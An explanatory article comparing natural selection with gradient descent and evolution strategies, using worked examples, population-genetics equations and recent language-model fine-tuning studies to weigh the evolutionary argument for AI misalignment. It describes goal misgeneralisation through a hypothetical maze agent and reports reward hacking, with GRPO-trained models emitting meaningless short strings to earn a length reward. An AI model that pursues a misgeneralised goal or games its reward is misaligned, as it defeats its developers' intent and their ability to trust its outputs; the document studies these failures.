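# Natural selection and gradient descent compared: which is the blunter optimiser, and what the comparison says about AI alignment

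## The two processes and the argument that connects them

Natural selection and gradient descent are search processes that produce complicated, working systems without anyone designing the parts. Natural selection is the change in gene frequencies that results when some variants leave more copies than others. Over hundreds of millions of years, it produced the human brain. Gradient descent trains neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. It computes how a network's error would change with each number, then moves all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Most of the abilities of today's chatbots and AI agents come from this training.

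Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, often draw conclusions about gradient descent from natural selection. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, yet the humans it produced use contraception. These writers argue that trained AI systems will likewise pursue goals other than those their training favoured. The strength of this argument depends on how alike the two processes are, and people who have compared them disagree even about which is the cruder optimiser.

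### Natural selection in a population of moths

An organism's genome is its complete set of DNA. The *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) defines an allele as one of two or more versions of the DNA at a given place in the genome. An animal inherits two alleles for each place, one from each parent.

The peppered moth has a pale form and a dark one, and the difference is inherited. During the industrial revolution, soot blackened the tree bark where the moths rest by day, and the dark form became common. Since 1970 the bark has been cleaner, and the dark form has declined fast. The classical explanation is that birds eat whichever moths stand out. After critics attacked this explanation, the biologist Michael Majerus ran a last experiment to answer them. Cook, Grant and colleagues published the results in *Selective bird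 predation on the peppered moth* (2012).

An example with invented figures shows how such a change builds up. Suppose that 10 per cent of the gene copies in a population are the dark allele, and that each dark copy leaves 1.1 copies in the next generation for every one that a pale copy leaves. One generation later the dark share is 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.90), or about 10.9 per cent. After fifty generations at the same advantage it is about 93 per cent. The share grows because dark copies leave more copies in each generation, without any moth trying to be dark and without any foresight in the process.

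Biologists call this success in leaving copies fitness. Because relatives carry many of the same alleles, they also use a wider measure, inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in spreading copies of its genes through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives. A brother shares on average half of your genes and a cousin an eighth, so two brothers or eight cousins together carry as many copies of your genes, on average, as you do. Fitness also depends on surroundings, so the allele that spread on sooty bark was a handicap on clean bark.

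### Gradient descent with one parameter

The adjustable numbers in a neural network are called parameters, or weights. A loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, compares the loss to the height of a landscape and the parameters to map coordinates. The landscape is dark, and the only tool for finding low ground is a ball. If the ball is repeatedly allowed to roll a little and then stopped, it will reach a low point, though not necessarily the lowest one.

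Gradient descent changes each parameter θ by the rule θ → θ − ε · ∂J/∂θ, where J is the loss, ∂J/∂θ is the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter, and ε is a small number called the learning rate. Suppose a network has a single parameter and predicts y = θx, the only training example is x = 2 and y = 6, and the loss is half the squared error. Starting from θ = 1, the prediction is 2, the error is 4 and the loss is 8. The slope is −8, so with ε = 0.1 the parameter moves to 1.8 and the loss drops to 2.88. The next step takes θ to 2.28 and the loss to about 1.04. With further steps, θ approaches the correct value of 3.

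The same rule applies to billions of parameters at once. To first order, a step lowers the loss by ε times the sum of the squared slopes, so a small enough step helps whatever the network's internal structure. In practice, engineers compute the slopes on a small random batch of examples at each step, because going through the whole dataset every time would take too much computation.

Language models are trained this way in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The resulting model is knowledgeable but awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with more similar questions, because text often does. In the later stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, some procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. In the best-known version, people compare pairs of responses, a second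 model learns to predict which one they prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. This kind of reinforcement learning still uses slopes. Hanada shows that the basic update has the same form as in ordinary prediction training, except that the reward multiplies each response's contribution.

### What a process scores and what its products want

Fitness, loss and reward all play one role. Each is an outer objective, the quantity by which an optimising process scores what it produces. It is a separate question what the product itself pursues, if it pursues anything. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, make the separation with a bottle cap. Somebody optimised the cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap is not trying to do so. Most organisms are closer to the cap than one might think; a plant, in their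 account, runs on rules of thumb that selection has left it with. Humans also make plans and choose among them by what they want. Whatever an animal or an AI system pursues in this way is its learned goals. (Hubinger and colleagues use narrower terms, "base objective" and "mesa-objective", and keep the second for systems that carry out an explicit internal search.)

An outer objective and a learned goal can differ for a long time without anyone noticing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an AI agent that learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and nobody can tell from the rewards which goal the agent has learned. In a later maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the door, or it may navigate just as skilfully to a red object.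 A difference between the situations that shaped a system and those it meets later is called a distribution shift. If the system remains competent after the shift but no longer pursues the intended goal, the failure is called goal misgeneralisation.

The maze is a thought experiment, and it shows only that training data can leave a goal undetermined, not how often this would happen with a capable mind. To estimate that, people look to the human mind, the only capable mind they know.

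### The argument from human evolution

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness.
3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the relevant ways.
4. So trained AIs will probably not pursue what their training optimised them for.

Proponents of the comparison differ in how much they rely on it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people rarely care how common their alleles are in the population, and that some decide to have no children. But in a footnote they call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and say they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

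Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a much stronger claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argues that training a system hard on an exact loss function does not give it an internal representation of that function that it will keep pursuing in new surroundings. He points to humans as the only known case of an outer process producing a general intelligence, and expects the same result with AI. He also thinks the timing matters. The link between what humans wanted and how many children they had survived farming and broke only later, during a burst of technology that included contraception and took almost no time by the standards of natural selection.

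Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, brought the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents the argument using the example of food. Early humans who sought out energy-rich food survived more often, but they evolved a liking for the taste of sugar rather than a desire for calories. Once humans had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. An AI trained to win people's approval might, with similar control, find something that is to human flourishing what sucralose is to sugar.

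The argument has since become teaching material. Hanada's lecture notes call humans a "famous example" of a mismatch between what an optimiser selects for and what its product wants, and cite contraception and the taste for sweet food.

Of these uses, the existence proof is the modest one. Critics dispute premises 1 and 2, but if both hold, a single case is enough to show that a process can score its products on one thing and end up with minds that want another. This does not require premise 3. The "probably" in step 4, like any conclusion stronger than mere possibility, depends on the claim that gradient descent resembles natural selection, because one case supports a forecast about another only to the extent that the two are alike.

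Yudkowsky also has a second argument, which doesn't depend on the human case. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, which raise the loss. But it doesn't correct a goal that agrees with the outer objective on every training example and departs from it elsewhere, because that goal never raises the loss during training. In the MIRI essay he expects this of any outer process broadly like natural selection or gradient descent. The argument generalises the red-door maze example. It explains why training might leave a wrong goal in place, but gives less reason to think a wrong goal is likely to form.

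He also anticipated the objection to premise 3. In 2022 he wrote that some readers would say the human case does not carry over because gradient descent has "less of an information bottleneck", meaning that it can put more information into what it shapes. He replied that such readers rely on examples that produced no general intelligence and discount the only one that did. That is a fair complaint about evidence, but it leaves open whether the bottleneck makes a difference.

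Yudkowsky and Soares are more careful about the resemblance between the two processes than their critics sometimes acknowledge. They write in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online supplement, that both processes blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behaviour meets some requirement, but most of the page is about how the two differ.

### What "blunt" could mean

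The word "blunt" entered the discussion in 2023, when Yudkowsky appeared on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. He gave the human case as his reason for thinking that nobody knows how to give an AI even a simple goal, such as copying a strawberry cell for cell without destroying the world. Ryan Sean Adams, one of the hosts, summed up the argument by saying that our tools, like natural selection, are "too blunt" to program some sort of morality into a superintelligent system. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that they were also too blunt to get the strawberry.

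That exchange groups the two processes together without ranking them, but Yudkowsky had ranked them shortly before. He said gradient descent would do "a weirder thing" than natural selection, because natural selection has "a much narrower information bottleneck" and finds simpler solutions. He imagined an engineer whose AIs, trained by gradient descent, want thousands or millions of little things, none of them quite what the engineer intended. The engineer might then hope that natural selection, with its narrower bottleneck, would produce the simple goal. But Yudkowsky said that natural selection produced humans, and that gradient descent may well be worse. The claim that he thinks gradient descent is "blunter" comes from someone who summarised the debate online afterwards.

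The summary is easy to accept because "blunt" covers several properties, and which process is blunter may depend on the property.

Credit assignment means working out which parts of a system should be changed, given how the whole performed. Natural selection does this coarsely. When a bird eats a pale moth, every allele in that moth goes with it, including any that made it unusually good at digesting leaves. Gradient descent instead computes a separate slope for each parameter. Reinforcement learning makes this somewhat less precise, since one reward may have to cover a long response with good and bad stretches.

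A process can also be blunt if it learns little per step. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that natural selection, acting on human ancestors, could gain only a handful of bits of information per generation and had to fit everything it learned into a genome of about 750 megabytes. Gradient descent, by contrast, gets a slope for each of billions or trillions of parameters from a single batch of text. By this measure, natural selection looks much blunter.

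Yudkowsky's podcast remark was about how strongly a process prefers simple solutions. By that measure, a process that readily settles for many special cases is blunt if an engineer wants one clean goal, however much information it takes in. Natural selection looks blunt when measured by information per step because of its narrow bottleneck, but on his account the same bottleneck makes it less blunt in this sense, because a small genome has no room for many special cases. He therefore meant that gradient descent is the blunter optimiser, though a listener could take "narrow bottleneck" to mean the opposite.

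Last, a process may be blunt because it shapes the mind only indirectly. Natural selection changes genomes. A genome builds a brain, which then learns from a lifetime of experience that selection does not act on. Gradient descent has no genome in between and adjusts the network that does the thinking. In a reply to *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), a question posted on the forum LessWrong, Steven Byrnes argues that evolution has mostly been designing a learning algorithm. He adds that another school, in which he includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school.

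Both sides of the alignment debate cite that directness. The AI researcher Quintin Pope takes it as a reason to set the human case aside, while Yudkowsky and Soares take it as a reason to worry more. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that natural selection had so few genes to work with that the easiest way to make an ancestor seem like a good friend was sometimes to make them one, whereas gradient descent has room to store how a friend would act in one conversation after another without making the model a real friend.

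## How each process decides what to change

Unlike gradient descent, which begins each step with a calculation, natural selection involves no calculation. Under certain conditions the two processes still move in the same direction on average, but they differ greatly in how much random movement they add and in the resources each step requires.

### One step of gradient descent

Engineers compute the slopes with a method called backpropagation, which works the same way in a simple network with two parameters, a and b. The network multiplies its input x by a to get an intermediate value h, then multiplies h by b to get its prediction y. With x = 2, a = 1 and b = 2, h is 2 and y is 4. The correct answer is 6, so the error is −2 and the loss, half the squared error, is 2.

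Backpropagation starts at the output and works back towards the input. The slope of the loss with respect to y is the error, −2. Because y = b·h, the slope for b is −2 × 2 = −4, and the slope for h is also −2 × 2 = −4. Because h = a·x, the slope for a is −4 × 2 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.05, a moves to 1.4 and b to 2.2. The prediction becomes 6.16 and the loss drops to about 0.013. The method takes little computation because it reuses the slope for h to calculate the slope for a, instead of starting again from the loss.

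A layer with m inputs and m outputs has m² weights and takes about m² multiplications to run. Backpropagation needs another m² multiplications to pass slopes to the previous layer and m² more to get the slopes for the layer's own weights. A training step on one example therefore takes about three times as much computation as running the network on it, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a trillion. Nudging each parameter in turn and measuring the change in the loss would instead take seven billion runs per step for a network with seven billion parameters. Backpropagation does need extra memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values until the backward pass reaches them.

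Gradient descent assigns credit very finely, but only locally. Each slope gives the effect of a tiny change in one parameter, measured on the current batch of examples with all other parameters held fixed.

### One generation of natural selection

George Price published a general equation for one generation of selection in 1970:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄

Here z is any measurable trait, w is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. The first term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term depends on how much offspring differ from their parents, and is zero when they match their parents on average.

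The moth example from the previous section fits this equation if each gene copy counts as an individual, with z = 1 for a dark copy and z = 0 for a pale one. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 and the average w is 1.01, so the dark share rises by about 0.009, from 10 per cent to the same 10.9 per cent as before. The Price equation is a piece of accounting that holds for any population, but by itself it does not predict what happens after the next generation.

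An equation that Russell Lande published in 1979 is closer in form to gradient descent:

Δz̄ = Gβ

This time z̄ is a list of average traits, such as the length and depth of a bird's bill. β is a list of slopes, one for each trait, that show how steeply the logarithm of average fitness rises as that trait's average increases. G is a table of the heritable variation in the population, including how much the traits vary together. The equation assumes that many genes, each with a small effect, influence the traits.

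The learning rate multiplies the gradient in gradient descent, as G multiplies β in natural selection. An engineer picks the learning rate, while G depends on which variants the population happens to contain. If every bird has the same genes for bill length, length will not evolve however much a longer bill would help. When heritable variation in two traits is correlated, selection on one also changes the other. Suppose length and depth each have a heritable variance of 4 and a covariance of 2, and that β is 0.1 for length and 0 for depth. Length then increases by 0.4 and depth by 0.2, although a deeper bill gives the bird no advantage.

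Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a few assumptions, the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness, and that backpropagation is a far more efficient way to calculate the same update. Lande's equation supports this, except that G, the matrix of genetic variances and covariances among traits, can turn the direction of change well away from the steepest slope and can prevent change in some directions altogether.

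### The fate of one new mutation

Lande's equation describes a population that already has plenty of variation. New variation arrives one mutation at a time, and most useful mutations disappear by chance.

Suppose a mutation has an advantage s, so that each copy leaves on average 1 + s copies in the next generation, with the number varying at random around that average. With s = 0.01, the chance that the first copy leaves none at all is e^(−1.01), or 36 per cent. For a mutation with no advantage it is 37 per cent. Let π be the probability that the first copy's line never dies out. The line dies out only if the lines of all the copies it leaves die out, which gives 1 − π = e^(−(1+s)π), and for small s the solution is π ≈ 2s. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage therefore has about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through the population.

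A beneficial mutation that does spread takes a long time to do so. The ratio of mutant to ordinary copies grows by a factor of about 1 + s per generation, where s is the mutation's fitness advantage. In a population of N animals, which carry 2N copies, that ratio has to climb from about 1/(2N) to about 2N, which takes roughly 2 ln(2N)/s generations. For s = 0.01 and N = 10,000, this is about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years at 25 years per human generation. Many alleles can spread at the same time rather than one after another. Even so, 2,000 steps of gradient descent would adjust every parameter in a network 2,000 times.

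Genetic drift, the random part of the change in gene frequencies, can outweigh very small advantages. A mutation with no effect still has a 1/(2N) chance of taking over, which is 0.005 per cent for N = 10,000. By Motoo Kimura's standard formula, an advantage of one in 100,000 raises this chance to only 0.0061 per cent, and a disadvantage of the same size lowers it to 0.0041 per cent. As a rough guide, drift dominates when the size of the advantage or disadvantage, s, is smaller than 1/(4N). Large populations can therefore accumulate improvements that are too slight to accumulate in small ones.

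Random batches add noise to gradient descent too. But the effect of a small slope that keeps the same sign adds up over many batches, and a parameter that noise has pushed the wrong way can move back. An allele that drift has eliminated returns only if the same mutation happens again or a migrant brings it in.

### When mutation and selection approximate a gradient step

On a smooth loss surface, if a random change to a network's parameters lowers the loss slightly, the exact opposite change raises it by about the same amount. A process that keeps the helpful change more often than the harmful one will, on average, lower the loss.

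Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, turned this into an exact result. Their procedure adds an independent random number, with variance σ², to every parameter of one network. If the loss does not rise, it keeps the change. If the loss rises by ΔJ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔJ), where β (unrelated to Lande's β) sets how strict the selection is. As the mutations become very small, the average movement of each parameter θ per step approaches

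−(βσ²/2) · ∂J/∂θ

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Each parameter also makes random movements with variance σ². In the strictest version, which never accepts a rise in loss, the average movement still points straight downhill, but its length is the same on steep and gentle slopes.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with 90 parameters, single runs of mutation and selection fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, while the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it. In a deeper network with 7,489 parameters, averaging 100 runs gave almost the same parameter values as gradient descent. The match worsened as the mutations got larger.

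This gives some support to premise 3 of the argument from human evolution, that the two processes are alike in the relevant ways. When the correspondence holds, the resulting networks also behave alike on new data, as Whitelam and colleagues point out, so random mutation does not in itself lead to a different kind of solution. But the support is narrow, because their procedure mutates the network's parameters directly, with no genome that has to build a brain. It also matches gradient descent only on average, whereas human evolution was a single run.

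### Where the equivalence breaks

The mathematics assumes that the surface is nearly straight over the length of one mutation. Whitelam and colleagues found that larger mutations follow different dynamics but can still reduce the loss, and that very large ones produce no learning in a practical amount of time. A biological mutation can delete or duplicate a whole gene, and the slope at the starting point poorly predicts the effect of such a large change.

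The result also doesn't cover natural selection in species that reproduce sexually, because the procedure has one network and no mating. Recombination, the shuffling of parental DNA when an animal makes eggs or sperm, combines each allele with different ones every generation. The moth that died because of its pale wings also carried a good digestive allele, but other copies of that allele were in dark moths and survived. Over many generations, an allele's frequency comes to reflect its average effect across many genomes, so recombination makes natural selection's credit assignment considerably less crude than a single death suggests. Gradient descent has no direct counterpart to recombination, and it needs one less because it has a separate slope for each parameter.

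The correspondence also assumes a fixed loss, but fitness changes with the surroundings, as it did for the moths when the bark became cleaner, and with what other organisms do. A tree gains light by growing taller than its neighbours, but if every tree grows taller, none gains light and all have used resources to grow more wood. Selection can therefore continue for a long time without raising average fitness. Pretraining has a much steadier target, since the text does not change in response to the network's predictions. Reinforcement learning has a less steady one, because the model trains on its own responses, which change as it learns.

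The largest departure comes from alleles that spread even though they harm their carriers. An animal normally passes each of its two alleles of a gene to half its offspring, but a segregation distorter gets into more than half. House mice have one called the t haplotype, a group of genes that are inherited together. In males, it disables sperm that lack it, while sperm that carry it are resistant.

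Suppose a distorter reaches 90 per cent of a male carrier's offspring and the usual 50 per cent of a female's. While it is rare, it leaves 1.4 copies for every one that an ordinary allele leaves. If carriers also have a quarter fewer offspring than other animals, it leaves 1.4 × 0.75 = 1.05 copies, so it still gains 5 per cent per generation. In the Price equation, with whole animals as the individuals, the first term is negative because carriers have fewer offspring. The second term is positive and larger because, averaged over both sexes, more than half of those offspring inherit the distorter.

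No parameter in a neural network can spread at the expense of the others in this way, since a single loss determines all the slopes. Because some alleles can, Premise 1 of the argument, that natural selection optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness, is an approximation. It works as well as it does because most alleles get into only half the offspring.

### What a random search costs

Natural selection finds improvements by trying variants, and the number of trials it needs rises with the number of things that can vary. If a score depends linearly on n parameters, with a gradient of length 1, an experimenter can estimate the gradient by trying N random changes, weighting each by how much it raised the score, and averaging them. The estimate has an expected component of 1 along the true gradient. Its expected squared length is (N + n + 1)/N, and most of that lies in directions that don't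 affect the score. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about √(N/(N + n + 1)), where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle.

| Parameters (n) | Random trials (N) | Cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.995 |
| 7 billion | 30 | 0.00007 |

With a cosine of 0.10, a step of a given length gains a tenth of what it would gain in the best direction. The random search also needs 100 runs of the network to choose that step, while backpropagation finds the best direction exactly with about as much computation as three runs. In this example, the random search therefore makes roughly 300 times less progress for the same computation.

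In a model with billions of parameters, nearly every random change is almost at right angles to the useful direction. *Hyper-ES* (2026) proves a result of this kind and concludes that random search on language models needs a much smaller search space. According to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), most researchers assumed until recently that random search on these models would need thousands of trials per step to work.

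### One score for a whole answer

Gradient descent's advantage over natural selection in credit assignment is smaller in reinforcement learning. During pretraining, the model gets a separate error for each word it predicts, but in reinforcement learning it gets one reward for a whole response.

A standard method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO weights each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose one of four answers to a mathematics problem is correct and gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets a weight of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. The weight applies to the whole answer, so if the correct answer included a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too. If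 all four answers are wrong, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes assigning credit to individual words as difficult, and cites work suggesting that it may not help. GRPO assigns credit only coarsely across the words in an answer, but it uses backpropagation to work out how each parameter affected the probability of those words.

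### Evolution strategies on language models

Qiu and colleagues tested whether evolution strategies, which are coarse in both respects, could compete. These algorithms improve a network by trying random changes to its parameters and moving towards those that score well. Their version makes 30 altered copies of a language model, adding a small random number to every parameter, and scores each copy on the training questions. It then moves the original model by the average of the 30 random changes, weighted by how far each copy scored above or below the group's average. It needs no backpropagation, so it uses less memory. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million parameters, whereas Qiu and colleagues used 30 for models with up to eight billion.

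The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Evolution strategies beat both GRPO and an older reinforcement learning method, PPO, on all seven models. They improved accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. They raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while neither of the other methods got it above 0.5 per cent.

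Two later comparisons found a much smaller gap. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tested the same implementation of evolution strategies against a different implementation of GRPO on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, usually by no more than about four points. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used a newer model and four tasks, including chemistry and reading comprehension. Evolution strategies scored higher on every task when they ran for 300 steps, by 1.5 to about 5 points.

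| Study | Model | Countdown, evolution strategies (%) | Countdown, GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 78.6 | 74.5 |

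On the two models tested in both of the first two studies, Abdi and colleagues got far higher scores from GRPO than Qiu and colleagues did. Abdi and colleagues suggest that implementation, settings or evaluation may explain the difference. Weak GRPO runs therefore probably explain a good deal of the method's large lead in the original experiments, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned GRPO separately for each model. In slides for a 2026 conference, Qiu and colleagues report a consistent lead on Countdown but describe the method as competitive on mathematics benchmarks. Rough parity with GRPO is still surprising for a search whose steps point almost entirely in useless directions.

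### Why thirty trials are enough

Movement in a useless direction often does very little harm. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) splits each step into a useful part along the true gradient and a useless part at right angles to it. Using N trials leaves the expected useful part unchanged and shrinks the useless part by a factor of √N. For a model with seven billion parameters and 30 trials, the useless part is still about 15,000 times larger than the useful part. But in the paper's experiments, the improvement per step stopped growing at around 30 trials, because by then the useless part was too small to do noticeable harm.

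They also found that for most of training, all 30 altered copies could be worse than the original model while the original kept improving. Random changes in a space with so many dimensions all have nearly the same length, so they do roughly the same amount of general damage. The remaining differences in score indicate which changes had a helpful component, and averaging brings out those components. When Dailey and colleagues instead moved the model towards the single best copy, it learned more slowly.

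Evolution strategies differ from natural selection in an important way. They can build the next model from an average over 30 failures, including what the worst got wrong, while an animal inherits its genome from parents that managed to reproduce. Experiments with evolution strategies are therefore evidence about random search in general, but only loose evidence about the process that produced humans.

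The starting point also matters. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 1,000 random changes to each of several pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and found that the share of changes that improved performance on a task rose with model size. Such changes are extremely rare around an untrained network but common around a large pretrained one, although a change that helps with one task tends to hurt others. Gan and Isola also tested a method without repeated steps, in which they tried 5,000 random changes, kept the best 50 altered models and combined their answers by voting. With the same amount of training computation, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, although part of the gain came from better formatting of answers.

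*The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that only a few directions matter much when a pretrained model learns a new task, and that their number does not grow with the size of the model. Many random changes would then point partly in a useful direction. The formula for the cosine counts every parameter equally, so it overstates the difficulty if most parameters hardly affect the score.

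Even 30 copies may be more than necessary. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved capable models with only two copies per step, once they stopped rescaling the scores. With two copies, the usual rescaling turns any difference in score, however small, into the same pair of weights, +1 and −1. Cho and Han do not think two copies are always enough, but they show that some failures of small populations come from how the scores are processed.

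All of these language model experiments started with models pretrained by gradient descent. Dailey and colleagues trained a network from random starting values with 16 copies per step, but it had only 60,000 parameters and its task was to recognise handwritten digits. The results therefore show that random search can adjust a large model with little computation once gradient descent has built it, but they don't reduce the daunting amount of computation needed to build one by random search.

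### What else the search changes

Two methods that reach the same score can have different effects on abilities the score does not measure. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown using either evolution strategies or GRPO, and kept testing it on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score continued to fall and ended about 10 per cent below its best. The HellaSwag score stayed level with GRPO. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

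Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in succession, with 100 steps of evolution strategies for each, and found a milder version of the same pattern. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3 with GRPO. Scores on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Evolution strategies changed the parameters around 90 times as much in total, in a direction almost at right angles to GRPO's change. The size of the change from evolution strategies matched the prediction for a random walk, in which the squared distance grows with the number of parameters and steps and shrinks with the number of copies. GRPO left about 88 per cent of the parameters practically unchanged.

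The sideways movement that does no harm in a single step can thus build up over a long run. Liang and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why the training reward itself often rises, peaks and then declines when the settings stay fixed. They saw the same pattern under GRPO, so it is not unique to evolution strategies.

The evidence suggests that evolution strategies are less prone than GRPO to reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct one, without checking whether the answers were right. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless there was a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies reached similar rewards without the penalty and never produced such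 strings. Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies favour a region of parameter space where many slightly altered models all score well, so a trick that depends on exact parameter values would not survive. They tested only one model and one simple reward, and their explanation gives no reason to expect evolution strategies to avoid tricks that still work after small alterations.

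## How much each process can learn and store

Yudkowsky and Soares write that natural selection works through a narrow bottleneck, by which they mean both that a genome can store little information and that selection adds little to it in each generation. A process can have plenty of storage but fill it slowly, like a huge library that gets one new book a year. Both storage and rate are usually measured in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely, and eight bits make a byte.

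### What a genome can hold

Yudkowsky's estimate of the genome's room for a brain comes from a chatroom conversation that Alexander and Yudkowsky published. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, asked him how selection differs from gradient descent. Yudkowsky answered that it was about the size of the bottleneck, and worked out the size in three steps:

1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds 750 megabytes.
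2. If 90 per cent of that is junk DNA, 75 megabytes remain.
3. If 10 per cent of the remainder specifies how to wire a brain, the wiring instructions take up 7.5 megabytes.

Only the 750 megabytes is solid. The two percentages are round guesses, which Yudkowsky introduces with "let's say".

The figure for junk DNA has some support. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, cite evidence that less than 15 per cent of the human genome is under detectable selection. They expect even those parts to hold less than two bits per base, because other sequences would often do the same job. But they think the rest of the genome could hold a considerable amount of information, spread thinly over many sites. The share for wiring is harder to check, since a gene that helps to build the brain may also help to build a kidney. Replacing Yudkowsky's two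 guesses with 15 per cent for the share under selection and one half for the share used for wiring gives 56 megabytes.

His argument holds even with an error of that size. Yudkowsky gives the brain 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. At 7.5 megabytes, the genome has one bit for every 1.7 million synapses, and at 56 megabytes it has one for every 220,000. Either way, the genome is too small to list the connections and can only contain rules for growing them. An adult brain holds far more information than the genome, and most of it comes from experience.

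### What a network can hold

Yudkowsky and Soares use Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, as their example of a large network. Its 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, over 1,000 times as much as the 750 megabytes of the whole human genome and 108,000 times as much as the 7.5 megabytes. But the file size overstates how much the network has learned, much as the size of the genome overstates how much information selection has put into it.

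In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information language models can store in their parameters. They trained networks on random strings of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Random strings have no pattern, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorising them, and the researchers could calculate how many bits it had stored from how much its predictions improved. As the dataset grew, the stored total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

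Other set-ups give lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found about 2 bits per parameter when a network was trained on each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit when it was trained on each fact 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on another family of networks and found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

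| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Implied capacity of a 405-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 182 gigabytes |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 | 101 gigabytes |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures per fact | 1 | 51 gigabytes |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 40 gigabytes |

The figures in the right-hand column are extrapolated well beyond the data. Morris and colleagues' table of capacities, for example, covers networks of up to about seven million parameters. But 40 gigabytes is more than 5,000 times Yudkowsky's figure for brain wiring and about 50 times the whole genome, so no plausible correction would reverse the comparison.

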